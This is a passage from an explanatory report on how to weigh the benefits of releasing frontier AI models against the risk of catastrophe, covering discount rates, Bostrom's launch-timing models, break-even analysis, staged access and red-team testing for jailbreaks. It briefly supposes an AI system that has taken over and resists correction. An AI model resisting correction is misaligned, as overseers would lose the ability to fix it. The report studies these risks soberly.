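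People inside AI companies may also be sincerely too optimistic. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) note that insiders often predict economic growth of 10 percent a year or more, and in one case 100 percent. They consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest that insiders may extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work fastest, and that motivated reasoning may contribute.

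Economists' forecasts could instead be too low. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median economist expected US growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050 even if AI progress by 2030 was rapid, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. The survey closed in February 2026, so it doesn't account for what models have done since. Jones notes that electricity and computers never lifted American growth much above 2 percent a year, but that growth might have slowed without them. A technology can therefore be worth a great deal even if the growth rate barely changes.

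Some forecasts leave out the danger that the decision is about. RAND found that an economy that embraced AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to tools, but the scenario assumes that developers have solved the safety problems. An analyst who uses such a figure should count the gain only in cases where no catastrophe happens.

Unforeseen uses, by contrast, make the estimate too low, because an analyst can only value uses that someone has thought of. In a small survey in December 2024, the typical user would have given up AI for a month for 52 cents. By March 2026 the figure was about 20 times as high. Better models explain part of the change, but people had also found more to do with them. This omission probably matters most for general access, where millions of people try things the developer never considered.

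### What analysts can measure

| Quantity | Evidence available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Users' surplus from all AI | Repeated surveys | The share due to one model |
| Cost of a correct answer | Tests of old and new models | Whether the tests resemble real work |
| Business productivity | Trials in particular jobs; national statistics | One model's effect on the whole economy |
| Defensive security | Flaws found and repaired | Attacks that never happened; how soon defenders would get a substitute |
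| Scientific and medical results | Results already achieved | Future results, and when they would have come anyway |
| Safety research | Papers and methods | The change in the probability of catastrophe |
| Unforeseen uses | Experience with earlier models | Any direct estimate |

Tests can at least show whether 10 percent is a sensible size for one model's advantage. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) followed 18 models released between March 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the lowest cost per correct answer fell 14- to 15-fold, an average drop of about 15 percent per release, though this doesn't measure how much more useful the answers became.

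A developer could measure the gain to users more directly by adapting the survey method. It could pay a random sample of users to go back to the previous model for a month, rather than asking them to give up all AI. Before release, only staff and early testers have used the new model, and they are likely to value it more than most people would. The developer can therefore get a representative answer only after a general release, but it could use that answer when deciding about the next model.

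## Weighing benefits now against catastrophe later

A delay mostly reduces benefits over the next few months or years, while the catastrophe it might prevent could destroy benefits for centuries. To compare them, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give benefits in later years. The general formula does this with a discount rate, and most of the examples so far have used 3 percent, with no explanation of where that figure comes from.

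### What goes into a discount rate

Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. A separate reason to discount later benefits is that people may be richer in 30 years, in which case an extra dollar will help them less than it helps people now. A third is the risk that nobody will be alive to enjoy those benefits.

The standard formula comes from the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, in 1928:

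r = δ + η × g

Here δ covers pure time preference and usually the hazard, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast the value of extra income falls as consumption rises. With δ = 0.1 percent, η = 1.5 and g = 2 percent, the discount rate is 0.1 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.1 percent, nearly all of it due to growth.

This rate is suitable for money but not for lives. At 3.1 percent, 100 deaths 50 years from now count as 22 deaths today, even though the victims' higher incomes don't make their deaths matter less. At 0.1 percent, they count as 95. An analyst who has converted deaths into dollars can make much the same correction by letting the value of a statistical life rise with income.

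AI could also change the growth rate, g. If it raised growth to 10 percent, the discount rate would be 15.1 percent, and $50 billion in ten years would be worth $12 billion today, compared with about $37 billion at a 3 percent discount rate. A catastrophe that left people poorer would make growth negative, so a dollar lost afterwards could count for more than a dollar today. Using one discount rate for both futures therefore overstates the gains from success and understates the losses from failure.

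Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", and many philosophers agree. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a version of it in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. They argue that we have some reason to put our contemporaries first, because only people alive now can help them, whereas later generations can get help from us and from each other. The argument doesn't establish how strong the preference should be, and they doubt that it weakens the case for preventing extinction.

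The hazard is the least controversial part of δ. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent yearly chance of human extinction, or 9.5 percent over a century, and included nothing else in δ. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that the rate should include only background risk, meaning risk that the decision doesn't affect. Adding a release's own risk to the discount rate would count it twice, because the general formula already includes that risk in the *p* terms, multiplied by a loss that covers the later benefits it would cut off.

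For someone who cares only about people already alive, the relevant hazard is ordinary mortality, about 0.8 percent a year in 2021.

### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Suppose an analyst thinks the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. Averaging the two rates gives 3 percent, but averaging the discount weights they imply gives a different answer.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Single rate that gives this weight |
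|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.952 | 0.971 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.051 | almost 0 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

Over long periods the 5 percent case contributes almost nothing, so the average depends on the 1 percent case. Martin Weitzman argued from this in 1998 that analysts should discount the far future at the lowest rate that might be right. Christian Gollier objected in 2004 that if analysts compare projects by their value at the end of the period instead of today, the same uncertainty raises the rate towards the highest one that might be right. Most economists who have studied the puzzle since then accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why it holds.

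A discount rate that falls over time increases the loss assigned to extinction. At a constant 3 percent, losing all future years is about as bad as losing 33 years at today's value. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, the effective rate falls over time, and the loss is equivalent to 60 years, the average of 100 years at 1 percent and 20 years at 5 percent. For a six-month delay, the constant and falling rates give practically the same result.

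### A rule for when to stop waiting

Jones's stopping rule gives the time at which to switch AI off. A related rule gives the time at which to launch it, if safety work is making the launch less dangerous. In the simplest case, a successful launch is worth V, while a catastrophe and the time spent waiting are both worth nothing. Let p(t) be the probability that a launch after t years causes a catastrophe, r the discount rate without any hazard, and h the background hazard rate. The value today of planning to launch after t years is

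W(t) = e^(−(r + h)t) × [1 − p(t)] × V

Waiting a little longer raises the chance of surviving the launch but shrinks everything else at the rate r + h. It is worthwhile as long as

(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) > r + h

If the risk is 10 percent and falls by two percentage points a year, the left side is 0.02/0.90 = 2.2 percent. Waiting is therefore better at a combined rate of 1 percent, and launching is better at 3 percent. Comparing the two dates directly gives the same answer. Launching now is worth 0.90V, while launching in a year is worth 0.92V/1.01 = 0.911V at the 1 percent rate and 0.92V/1.03 = 0.893V at the 3 percent rate.

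The best time to launch comes when safety progress slows down. If each year's work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the yearly gains shrink as the risk falls. At a combined rate of 1 percent, the best launch date is then after about 3.8 years, when the risk is down to 4.3 percent.

Life during the wait is usually worth something too. If each year of it is worth v, the rule becomes

(yearly fall in p + v/V) / (1 − p) > r + h

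Suppose a successful launch is worth 100 years of life as it is now. Then v/V is 1 percent and the left side rises to 0.03/0.90 = 3.3 percent, so waiting is better even at a combined rate of 3 percent. The years before launch matter less when people expect more from the technology. If success is worth 1,000 years of life as it is now, the left side is only 2.3 percent, and launching is better at the same combined rate.

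### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this kind of model for humanity as a whole in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics have made. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will eventually die without radically better medicine.

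The paper starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

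(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if life also became twice as good.

The result depends heavily on counting years in distant centuries as much as years now. At a 3 percent discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk that passes the test therefore drops from 97 to 44 percent.

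### How long the models say to wait

In the next model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The model finds the launch date that gives living people the most expected years of life. The table shows some of the results.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 20%, no discounting | Initial risk 20%, 3% rate | Initial risk 50%, no discounting | Initial risk 50%, 3% rate |
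|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because waiting gains little if the work is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Long waits also make sense when the initial risk is very high.

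Discounting lengthens the waits in this table, whereas in the simple rule a higher discount rate favours launching. The results differ because life during the wait has value here, and most of the reward for success lies centuries away, where discounting shrinks it most. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, a higher discount rate again favours launching sooner.

Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years of life lose value at a 3 percent discount rate and life after the launch is twice as good as now. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal launch comes after 8.4 years, when the risk is still 20.6 percent.

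The model makes the short waits look better than they are because it overstates how many people would die in the first few years. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives people 40 more years on average but is about three times the actual rate. In the undiscounted case with a 20 percent risk falling by a tenth each year, a death rate of 0.8 percent would lengthen the best wait from 8 months to almost 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

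A more elaborate model separates the time until superintelligence is possible from a deliberate pause before deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 percent and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. This is the basis for the paper's main advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

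Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed phases ends. The 3.6-month pause covers the 0.3-year phase of fastest progress, and the 1.3-year pause ends with the next phase. The advice to pause after building the system rather than before follows if safety work speeds up at that point, but the recommended lengths largely come from assumed phase lengths that nobody has measured.

In another version, developers don't know the risk and learn about it from safety tests. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. This policy improved the expected result in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent, provided that the people in charge act on the test results.

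The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the wait for everyone.

Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and assumes a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Real pauses can backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later pauses, move the work to less careful developers or the military, or become permanent. Computing power could also accumulate during a pause and cause a more dangerous jump in capability afterwards.

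### Objections and replies

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist, and many readers objected to this. One commenter rebuilt the undiscounted model, assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. Even this small concern for future people lengthens the recommended wait from 8 months to 11 years, if the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. People alive today would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

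Bostrom replies that counting only existing people may not be the correct view, but is worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible one. He adds that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. That is true, but governments can favor current citizens without being indifferent to whether anyone is alive centuries from now.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that trade monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to prefer it to the gamble, because the 240 million survivors could rebuild.

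Bostrom answers that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. There may also be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting technology advance, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These points are fair, but the objection also applies to the later models at lower risks. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the undiscounted model is when the risk reaches 32 percent, which is equivalent to about 2.5 billion certain deaths.

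Critics also ask why superintelligence should be the only route to a much longer life. The paper considers a medical breakthrough that arrives first, and finds that it could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. But it never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though it models safety progress in great detail. In the comments, Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, and says it has been slow so far but less advanced AI might speed it up. He is less hopeful about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), since hardly anyone signs up for it.

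Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is angrier, partly because Bostrom's earlier work drew so much attention to the risk of extinction. Häggström objects that the analysis measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. Most people would not accept a 95 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, or even a 1 percent chance, in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom's paper also never mentions consent, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown its conclusions, and fears that policymakers will take them literally.

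Bostrom has answered similar points from other readers by comparing the decision about AI to one about surgery. A patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds, and so can whoever decides about AI. Bostrom also expects that the decision process will not be fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which decision to push for. These replies explain why someone might do the calculation, but they don't meet the demand for consent, because a surgeon who finds that an operation would raise a patient's life expectancy still has to ask the patient.

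### A delay of months for one model

Bostrom's models are about when humanity gets superintelligence, and a decision about one frontier model may hardly change that date. The 170,000 daily deaths come to 31 million in six months, but they count against a six-month delay only if the model would have prevented them. If the delay put off the new medicine by a single day, about 170,000 more people would die. Cutting the chance of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points would offset those deaths, even counting only people alive today, but nobody can measure how much a delay would change either the medicine's arrival or the chance of extinction.

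The choice of discount rate matters little over a six-month delay. If a release would bring a one-time benefit of $50 billion, receiving it six months later costs about $0.2 billion at an annual rate of 1 percent and $1.2 billion at 5 percent. But if a rival will match the model within those six months, the developer could lose the full $50 billion by waiting. If a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, a delay that only postpones the benefit has to cut the probability of catastrophe by about 0.001 to 0.006 percentage points to be justified, while a delay that loses the whole benefit has to cut it by 0.25 points. Analysts with limited time should therefore focus on estimating the rival's schedule and what the safety team could achieve in six months.

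The advice to pause late carries over to some extent. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to give up some of its lead by pausing, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up, though any lead is probably only a few months at present. The advice also favours studying a finished model before release over postponing its training, if researchers learn more from the finished model. But staff can already use a finished model to help build its successor, so the pause has to cover that work too.

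## A release choice worked through with numbers

An analyst can combine a list of options, a value for each outcome and a probability of catastrophe under each option in one calculation. All the numbers in the example below are invented. A developer has finished a frontier model and is deciding what to do with it for the next year. It can withhold the model, give vetted users access for some months before a general release, offer general hosted access now, or publish the weights now.

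The analysis counts only one kind of catastrophe, which kills a million people. At $10 million per death, a round figure for the value of a statistical life, the loss is $10 trillion. Compared with withholding the model, general release now raises the probability of this catastrophe over the year by *p*. Starting with vetted users raises it by only 0.3*p*, because they find some of the flaws before the public gets access. Releasing the weights openly raises it by 3*p*.

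### The payoff table

The net value of each option is its benefit over withholding, minus the added probability of catastrophe multiplied by $10,000 billion. In the formulas, *p* is a fraction, so 0.1 percent is 0.001.

| Option | Benefit over withholding ($ billion) | Added probability | Net value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access, then general release | 14 | 0.3*p* | 14 − 3,000*p* |
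| General release now | 20 | *p* | 20 − 10,000*p* |
| Open weights | 25 | 3*p* | 25 − 30,000*p* |

The next table gives the net values, in billions of dollars, for five values of *p*.

| *p* | Withhold | Vetted access first | General release now | Open weights | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 13.7 | 19 | 22 | Open weights |
| 0.05% | 0 | 12.5 | 15 | 10 | General release |
| 0.1% | 0 | 11 | 10 | −5 | Vetted access |
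| 0.3% | 0 | 5 | −10 | −65 | Vetted access |
| 1% | 0 | −16 | −80 | −275 | Withhold |

The break-even probability for two options is the value of *p* at which they are equally good. Setting the formulas equal gives three points where the best option changes:

- Open weights and general release: 25 − 30,000*p* = 20 − 10,000*p*, so *p* = 5/20,000 = 0.025 percent.
- General release and vetted access: 20 − 10,000*p* = 14 − 3,000*p*, so *p* = 6/7,000, or about 0.086 percent.
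- Vetted access and withholding: 14 − 3,000*p* = 0, so *p* = 14/3,000, or about 0.47 percent.

Leaving vetted access off the list of options would again distort the choice, because general release would then seem best for any *p* up to 0.2 percent.

### Three changes within a narrow range

The highest of the three break-even points is about 19 times the lowest, which is a narrow range for this kind of estimate. In the earlier example, multiplying four uncertain factors gave a 90 percent interval that spanned a factor of about 100, even with independent errors. So two analysts could agree on the benefits, the loss and the effect of vetting, but differ enough on *p* that one recommended publishing the weights and the other recommended withholding the model, and neither could prove the other's value wrong.

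Experts disagree even more about AI as a whole. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) places the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimates at the very bottom of the expert range and represents them by setting two of its probabilities at 1 percent. Jones cites expert estimates with a mean above 10 percent. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes "doomers" who consider the catastrophe all but inevitable. None of these estimates can serve as *p*, because they cover existential risk from all future AI, while *p* covers one model in one year. But people who disagree that much about the total risk are unlikely to agree closely on one model's share of it.

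The size of the loss matters as much as *p*, because the two enter the formulas only as a product. A loss ten times as large divides every break-even point by ten. If the catastrophe killed 10 million people, open weights would be best only when *p* is below 0.0025 percent, general release up to about 0.0086 percent, and vetted access up to about 0.047 percent. At a *p* of 0.05 percent, the developer should therefore choose general release if the catastrophe would kill one million people, but withhold the model if it would kill 10 million.

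Insurers may be able to narrow the range for the loss. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the US government should have insurers price the most severe AI risks, as it already does with terrorist attacks. Even with a better figure for the loss, *p* would still be uncertain.

### Which inputs change the choice

One-way sensitivity analysis shows which inputs deserve more work. The analyst starts from a base case, varies one input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the best option changes. If it does, the analyst records how much the developer would gain by switching.

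In the base case, *p* is 0.05 percent, and general release is the best option, worth $15 billion. The range for the value per death comes from the US health department, and the other ranges are invented.

| Input | Base value | Range | Best option at the low end | Best option at the high end | Largest gain from switching ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability *p* | 0.05% | 0.005% to 0.5% | Open weights | Withhold | 30 |
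| All benefits together | As in the first table | A third to three times | Vetted access | Open weights | 5 |
| Deaths in the catastrophe | 1 million | 300,000 to 3 million | Open weights | Vetted access | 4.5 |
| Risk from open weights, relative to general release | 3 times | 1.5 to 10 times | Open weights | General release | 2.5 |
| Value per death | $10 million | $6.6 million to $21.5 million | General release | Vetted access | 1.5 |
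| Benefit of vetted access | $14 billion | $9 billion to $18 billion | General release | Vetted access | 1.5 |
| Share of risk that remains with vetting | 30% | 10% to 80% | General release | General release | 0 |

The probability comes first by a wide margin. The quality of the vetting comes last. Even perfect vetting would make vetted access worth only $14 billion, less than general release, so in this base case a month spent studying the vetting would not change the choice.

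That ranking holds only near the base case. At a *p* of 0.3 percent, the best choice depends on the quality of the vetting. Vetted access is best and worth $5 billion, but withholding would be better if more than 47 percent of the risk remained despite the vetting. Analysts should repeat the exercise from several starting points. They should also explain each range, since a narrow range can make any input look unimportant.

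A published model shows how much a single input can matter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers when a state would break an international agreement on AI and race ahead. It assumes at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without coordination, and that winning the race is worth at most 1.5. Breaking the agreement is then rational only for a state that puts its odds of winning at about 3 to 1 or better. These figures fit a simple calculation in which keeping the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. A state then gains from breaking it only if its chance of winning is at least 1/(0.9 × 1.5) = 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the required chance falls to 56 percent. The paper acknowledges that its result is quite sensitive to this value, which nobody can measure.

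### Asking what would have to be true

An analyst who can't estimate *p* can use break-even analysis to find what *p* would have to be for an option to be the right choice. In the invented case, general release is better than vetted access only if it would cause fewer than one catastrophe in about 1,200 such releases. Experts may be able to say whether they believe that, even if none of them would give their own estimate of *p*.

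Regulators have long used the method. A draft white paper from HHS, the US health department, lists it first among the tools for dealing with uncertainty. Agencies have often given only a verbal description of effects they could not quantify, according to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026). A break-even figure is more useful because it shows how large the unquantified effect would need to be.

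In October 2025, the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to AI in Jackson and Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. The report examines the conditions under which the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks justify the costs. It uses past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI incidents that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more.

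Dividing a measure's yearly cost by the loss it might prevent gives how much it must lower the yearly probability of that loss to break even. A monitoring system that costs $100 million a year pays for itself if it prevents one $100 million incident every year, or one $10 billion incident every century. It also pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe by only 0.001 percentage points.

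Another RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), considers a much larger choice, whether to give up autonomous AI agents through 2045. It estimates that, to break even, giving them up would have to bring benefits the model leaves out, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP. If the only such benefit were a lower chance of a catastrophe costing ten years of GDP, that chance would have to fall by 12 to 28 percentage points.

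*The Economics of p(doom)* treats as unknown whether people could still correct an AI system that had taken over. In one scenario, the risk of immediate extinction is 0.003 percent, and extinction could also come after 50 years if the system resists correction. In that scenario, going ahead is worthwhile only if the probability that the system resists is below 1.2 percent.

Break-even analysis works best when the answer falls well outside the range that informed people consider plausible. If experts put *p* somewhere between 1 and 5 percent, they need no further precision to reject every kind of release in the invented case. If they put it between 0.01 and 1 percent, all three break-even points fall inside their range and the method settles nothing. (Rules based on regret or on the worst case need no value of *p*, but they have costs of their own.)

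A small break-even figure can also mislead. A reduction of 0.001 percentage points sounds easy to achieve, so people may approve the monitoring system without any evidence that it achieves even that. A developer can argue for release in the same way, by pointing out that its model would "only" have to advance a major cure by a few weeks.

### What the example leaves out

The sensitivity table varies one input at a time, but several may be wrong together. Suppose an optimist expects a *p* of 0.01 percent and 400,000 deaths, a pessimist expects 0.11 percent and 1.6 million deaths, and the analyst gives both views equal weight. Averaging each input separately gives a *p* of 0.06 percent and a million deaths, so the expected loss from general release is $6 billion. General release is then worth $14 billion and beats vetted access, at $12.2 billion. But the expected loss is $0.4 billion under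 the optimist's view and $17.6 billion under the pessimist's, and the average of those losses is $9 billion. With that average, vetted access is slightly better, at $11.3 billion against $11 billion. Analysts should calculate the results under each consistent view first, then average those results.

The example also ignores risk aversion. If the whole world shared the loss evenly from a combined wealth of $100 trillion, the square-root utility rule would lower the break-even points by less than 3 percent. Aversion to many deaths at once can matter far more. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.1 makes a million deaths in one event count as about 4 million, which divides every break-even point by about four. Sytsma's estimate also varies by a factor of more than two depending on attitudes to risk.

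Rivals behave the same way in every row of the payoff table. If general release made them hurry, and this raised the probability of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points, the value of general release would fall by another $3 billion. If starting with vetted users didn't make them hurry, the break-even point between the two options would fall by half, from 0.086 to 0.043 percent. If general release instead made rivals more careful, the break-even point would rise.

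Finally, the example leaves out any harm smaller than a million deaths. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that enough of these smaller harms could outweigh AI's benefits. Every incident in Jackson and Frelinger's scenarios falls well below a national or global catastrophe. The argument builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems.

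Suppose each incident costs $50 million and, in the invented case, vetted access leads to 10 incidents in the year, general release to 100 and open weights to 150. The benefits fall to $13.5 billion, $15 billion and $17.5 billion respectively. Open weights are then best only below 0.0125 percent, and general release is best only from there up to about 0.021 percent, while vetted access remains best up to 0.45 percent. The range in which general release is best shrinks to about a seventh of its former width, even though the probability of catastrophe has not changed.

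## Working out what staged access is worth and how long it should last

In the payoff table, general release follows vetted access after some months, whatever the vetted users find. In practice, a developer can look at the results and then expand access, hold it where it is or withdraw it. Staged access therefore gives the developer information and preserves its ability to stop. It can also give defenders a head start over attackers. An analyst can estimate roughly what these benefits are worth and compare them with the losses from waiting.

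### The most that evidence could be worth

Suppose the developer in that example doesn't know *p*, the added probability of catastrophe from general release. There is a 90 percent chance that *p* is 0.01 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent. Values are in billions of dollars.

| Option | If *p* is 0.01% | If *p* is 1% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access first | 13.7 | −16 | 10.7 |
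| General release now | 19 | −80 | 9.1 |
| Open weights | 22 | −275 | −7.7 |

Without more evidence, vetted access has the highest expected value, at $10.7 billion. If the developer could learn the true value of *p* before choosing, it would publish the weights in the good case and withhold the model in the bad one, which would raise the expected value to 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 0 = $19.8 billion. The value of information is the increase in expected value that evidence brings, here 19.8 − 10.7 = $9.1 billion. No test of *p* can be worth more than that in this example.

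Evidence has value only if it can change the decision. If a developer would go ahead with general release whatever a trial found, the developer would gain nothing from the results.

### The value of not committing yet

Economists first weighed the benefits of waiting for evidence against the drawbacks when they studied decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to irreversibly develop a natural area when later evidence may show that it was worth more untouched. They found that the chance to learn is a reason to hold back, even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

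Suppose a test would reveal *p* exactly but take three months, during which nobody could use the model. For simplicity, suppose also that the developer would lose a quarter of the year's benefits, avoid a quarter of the risk and be unable to change its choice afterwards. If it waited and learned nothing, its best option would be worth 0.75 × 10.73 = $8.05 billion. If it waited and learned *p*, the result would be worth 0.75 × 19.8 = $14.85 billion. The quasi-option value is the difference, $6.8 billion. Waiting costs 10.73 − 8.05 = $2.7 billion, so the test is worth $4.1 billion on balance.

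*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision but is bounded by it. Some of these conclusions change when the choice is a matter of degree, as when a developer can admit a few more users at a time.

Quasi-option value is highest for open weights, because the developer can't recall them. With hosted access, the developer keeps some ability to withdraw a model even after general release. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, and the company began removing access for all customers the same day. A developer that can withdraw access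 this quickly can also learn from a general release.

### What a limited trial can miss

Real trials don't reveal *p* exactly. Suppose a trial never raises a false alarm but, when *p* is 1 percent, detects the danger only some of the time. The developer withholds the model if the trial raises an alarm. The table leaves out losses from waiting.

| Chance that the trial detects the danger | Best choice if it finds nothing | Expected value ($ billion) | Worth of the evidence ($ billion) |
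|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Vetted access | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | General release | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| 80% | General release | 15.5 | 4.8 |
| 95% | Open weights | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| 100% | Open weights | 19.8 | 9.1 |

If the trial detects the danger 50 percent of the time, general release after a clean trial contributes 0.9 × 19 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 = $13.1 billion. A trial that kept everyone from using the model for three months would have to detect the danger about 65 percent of the time to make up for the loss from the delay. A trial in which vetted users do useful work can break even at a lower detection rate.

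Small trials can miss rare failures. If failures occur at random and users see none in *n* sessions, the analyst can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100,000 sessions without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 100 million sessions with the general public would produce about 3,000 failures.

Even in a larger trial, the good behaviour of vetted users would be weak evidence about misuse, because the developer chose them as people unlikely to attack anyone. Developers therefore hire testers to play the attackers. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups, which spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic believes the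 government issued its order because it had learned of a much narrower jailbreak. The company replied that the technique had turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. If that is right, the testing had not missed a serious danger, but the company and the government had not agreed on what finding would justify a recall.

### A head start for defenders

Staged access can reduce harm even if the developer learns nothing from it. *The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026, models this as a game in which a laboratory first chooses how many weeks to reserve a new model for defenders. During those weeks, attackers have only the previous generation. The laboratory can also release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from both sides.

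Defenders and attackers then compete over one or more software flaws for up to 48 weeks. Each side tries one action a week, which may fail:

- Defenders find a flaw, write a patch (a software repair), test it and ship it. It takes another nine weeks for every user to install it.
- Attackers find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, they can instead study it to work out what it repairs. An attacker with a working exploit can strike every week, but does less damage as more users install the patch.

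One unit of damage is one week's attack on an unpatched flaw. The laboratory wants to minimise the damage plus 0.05 units for each action defenders take and 0.05 for each week it keeps the model from attackers.

Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, who estimated the chances from benchmark results and developers' own reports. These are the average estimates for three of the five models they rated:

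| Action | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work backwards from a patch | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

An action with a 0.31 chance of success each week takes 1/0.31 = 3.2 weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview and work on a single flaw, an attacker therefore needs about 7 weeks to build an exploit, while a defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks and the defender usually finishes first.

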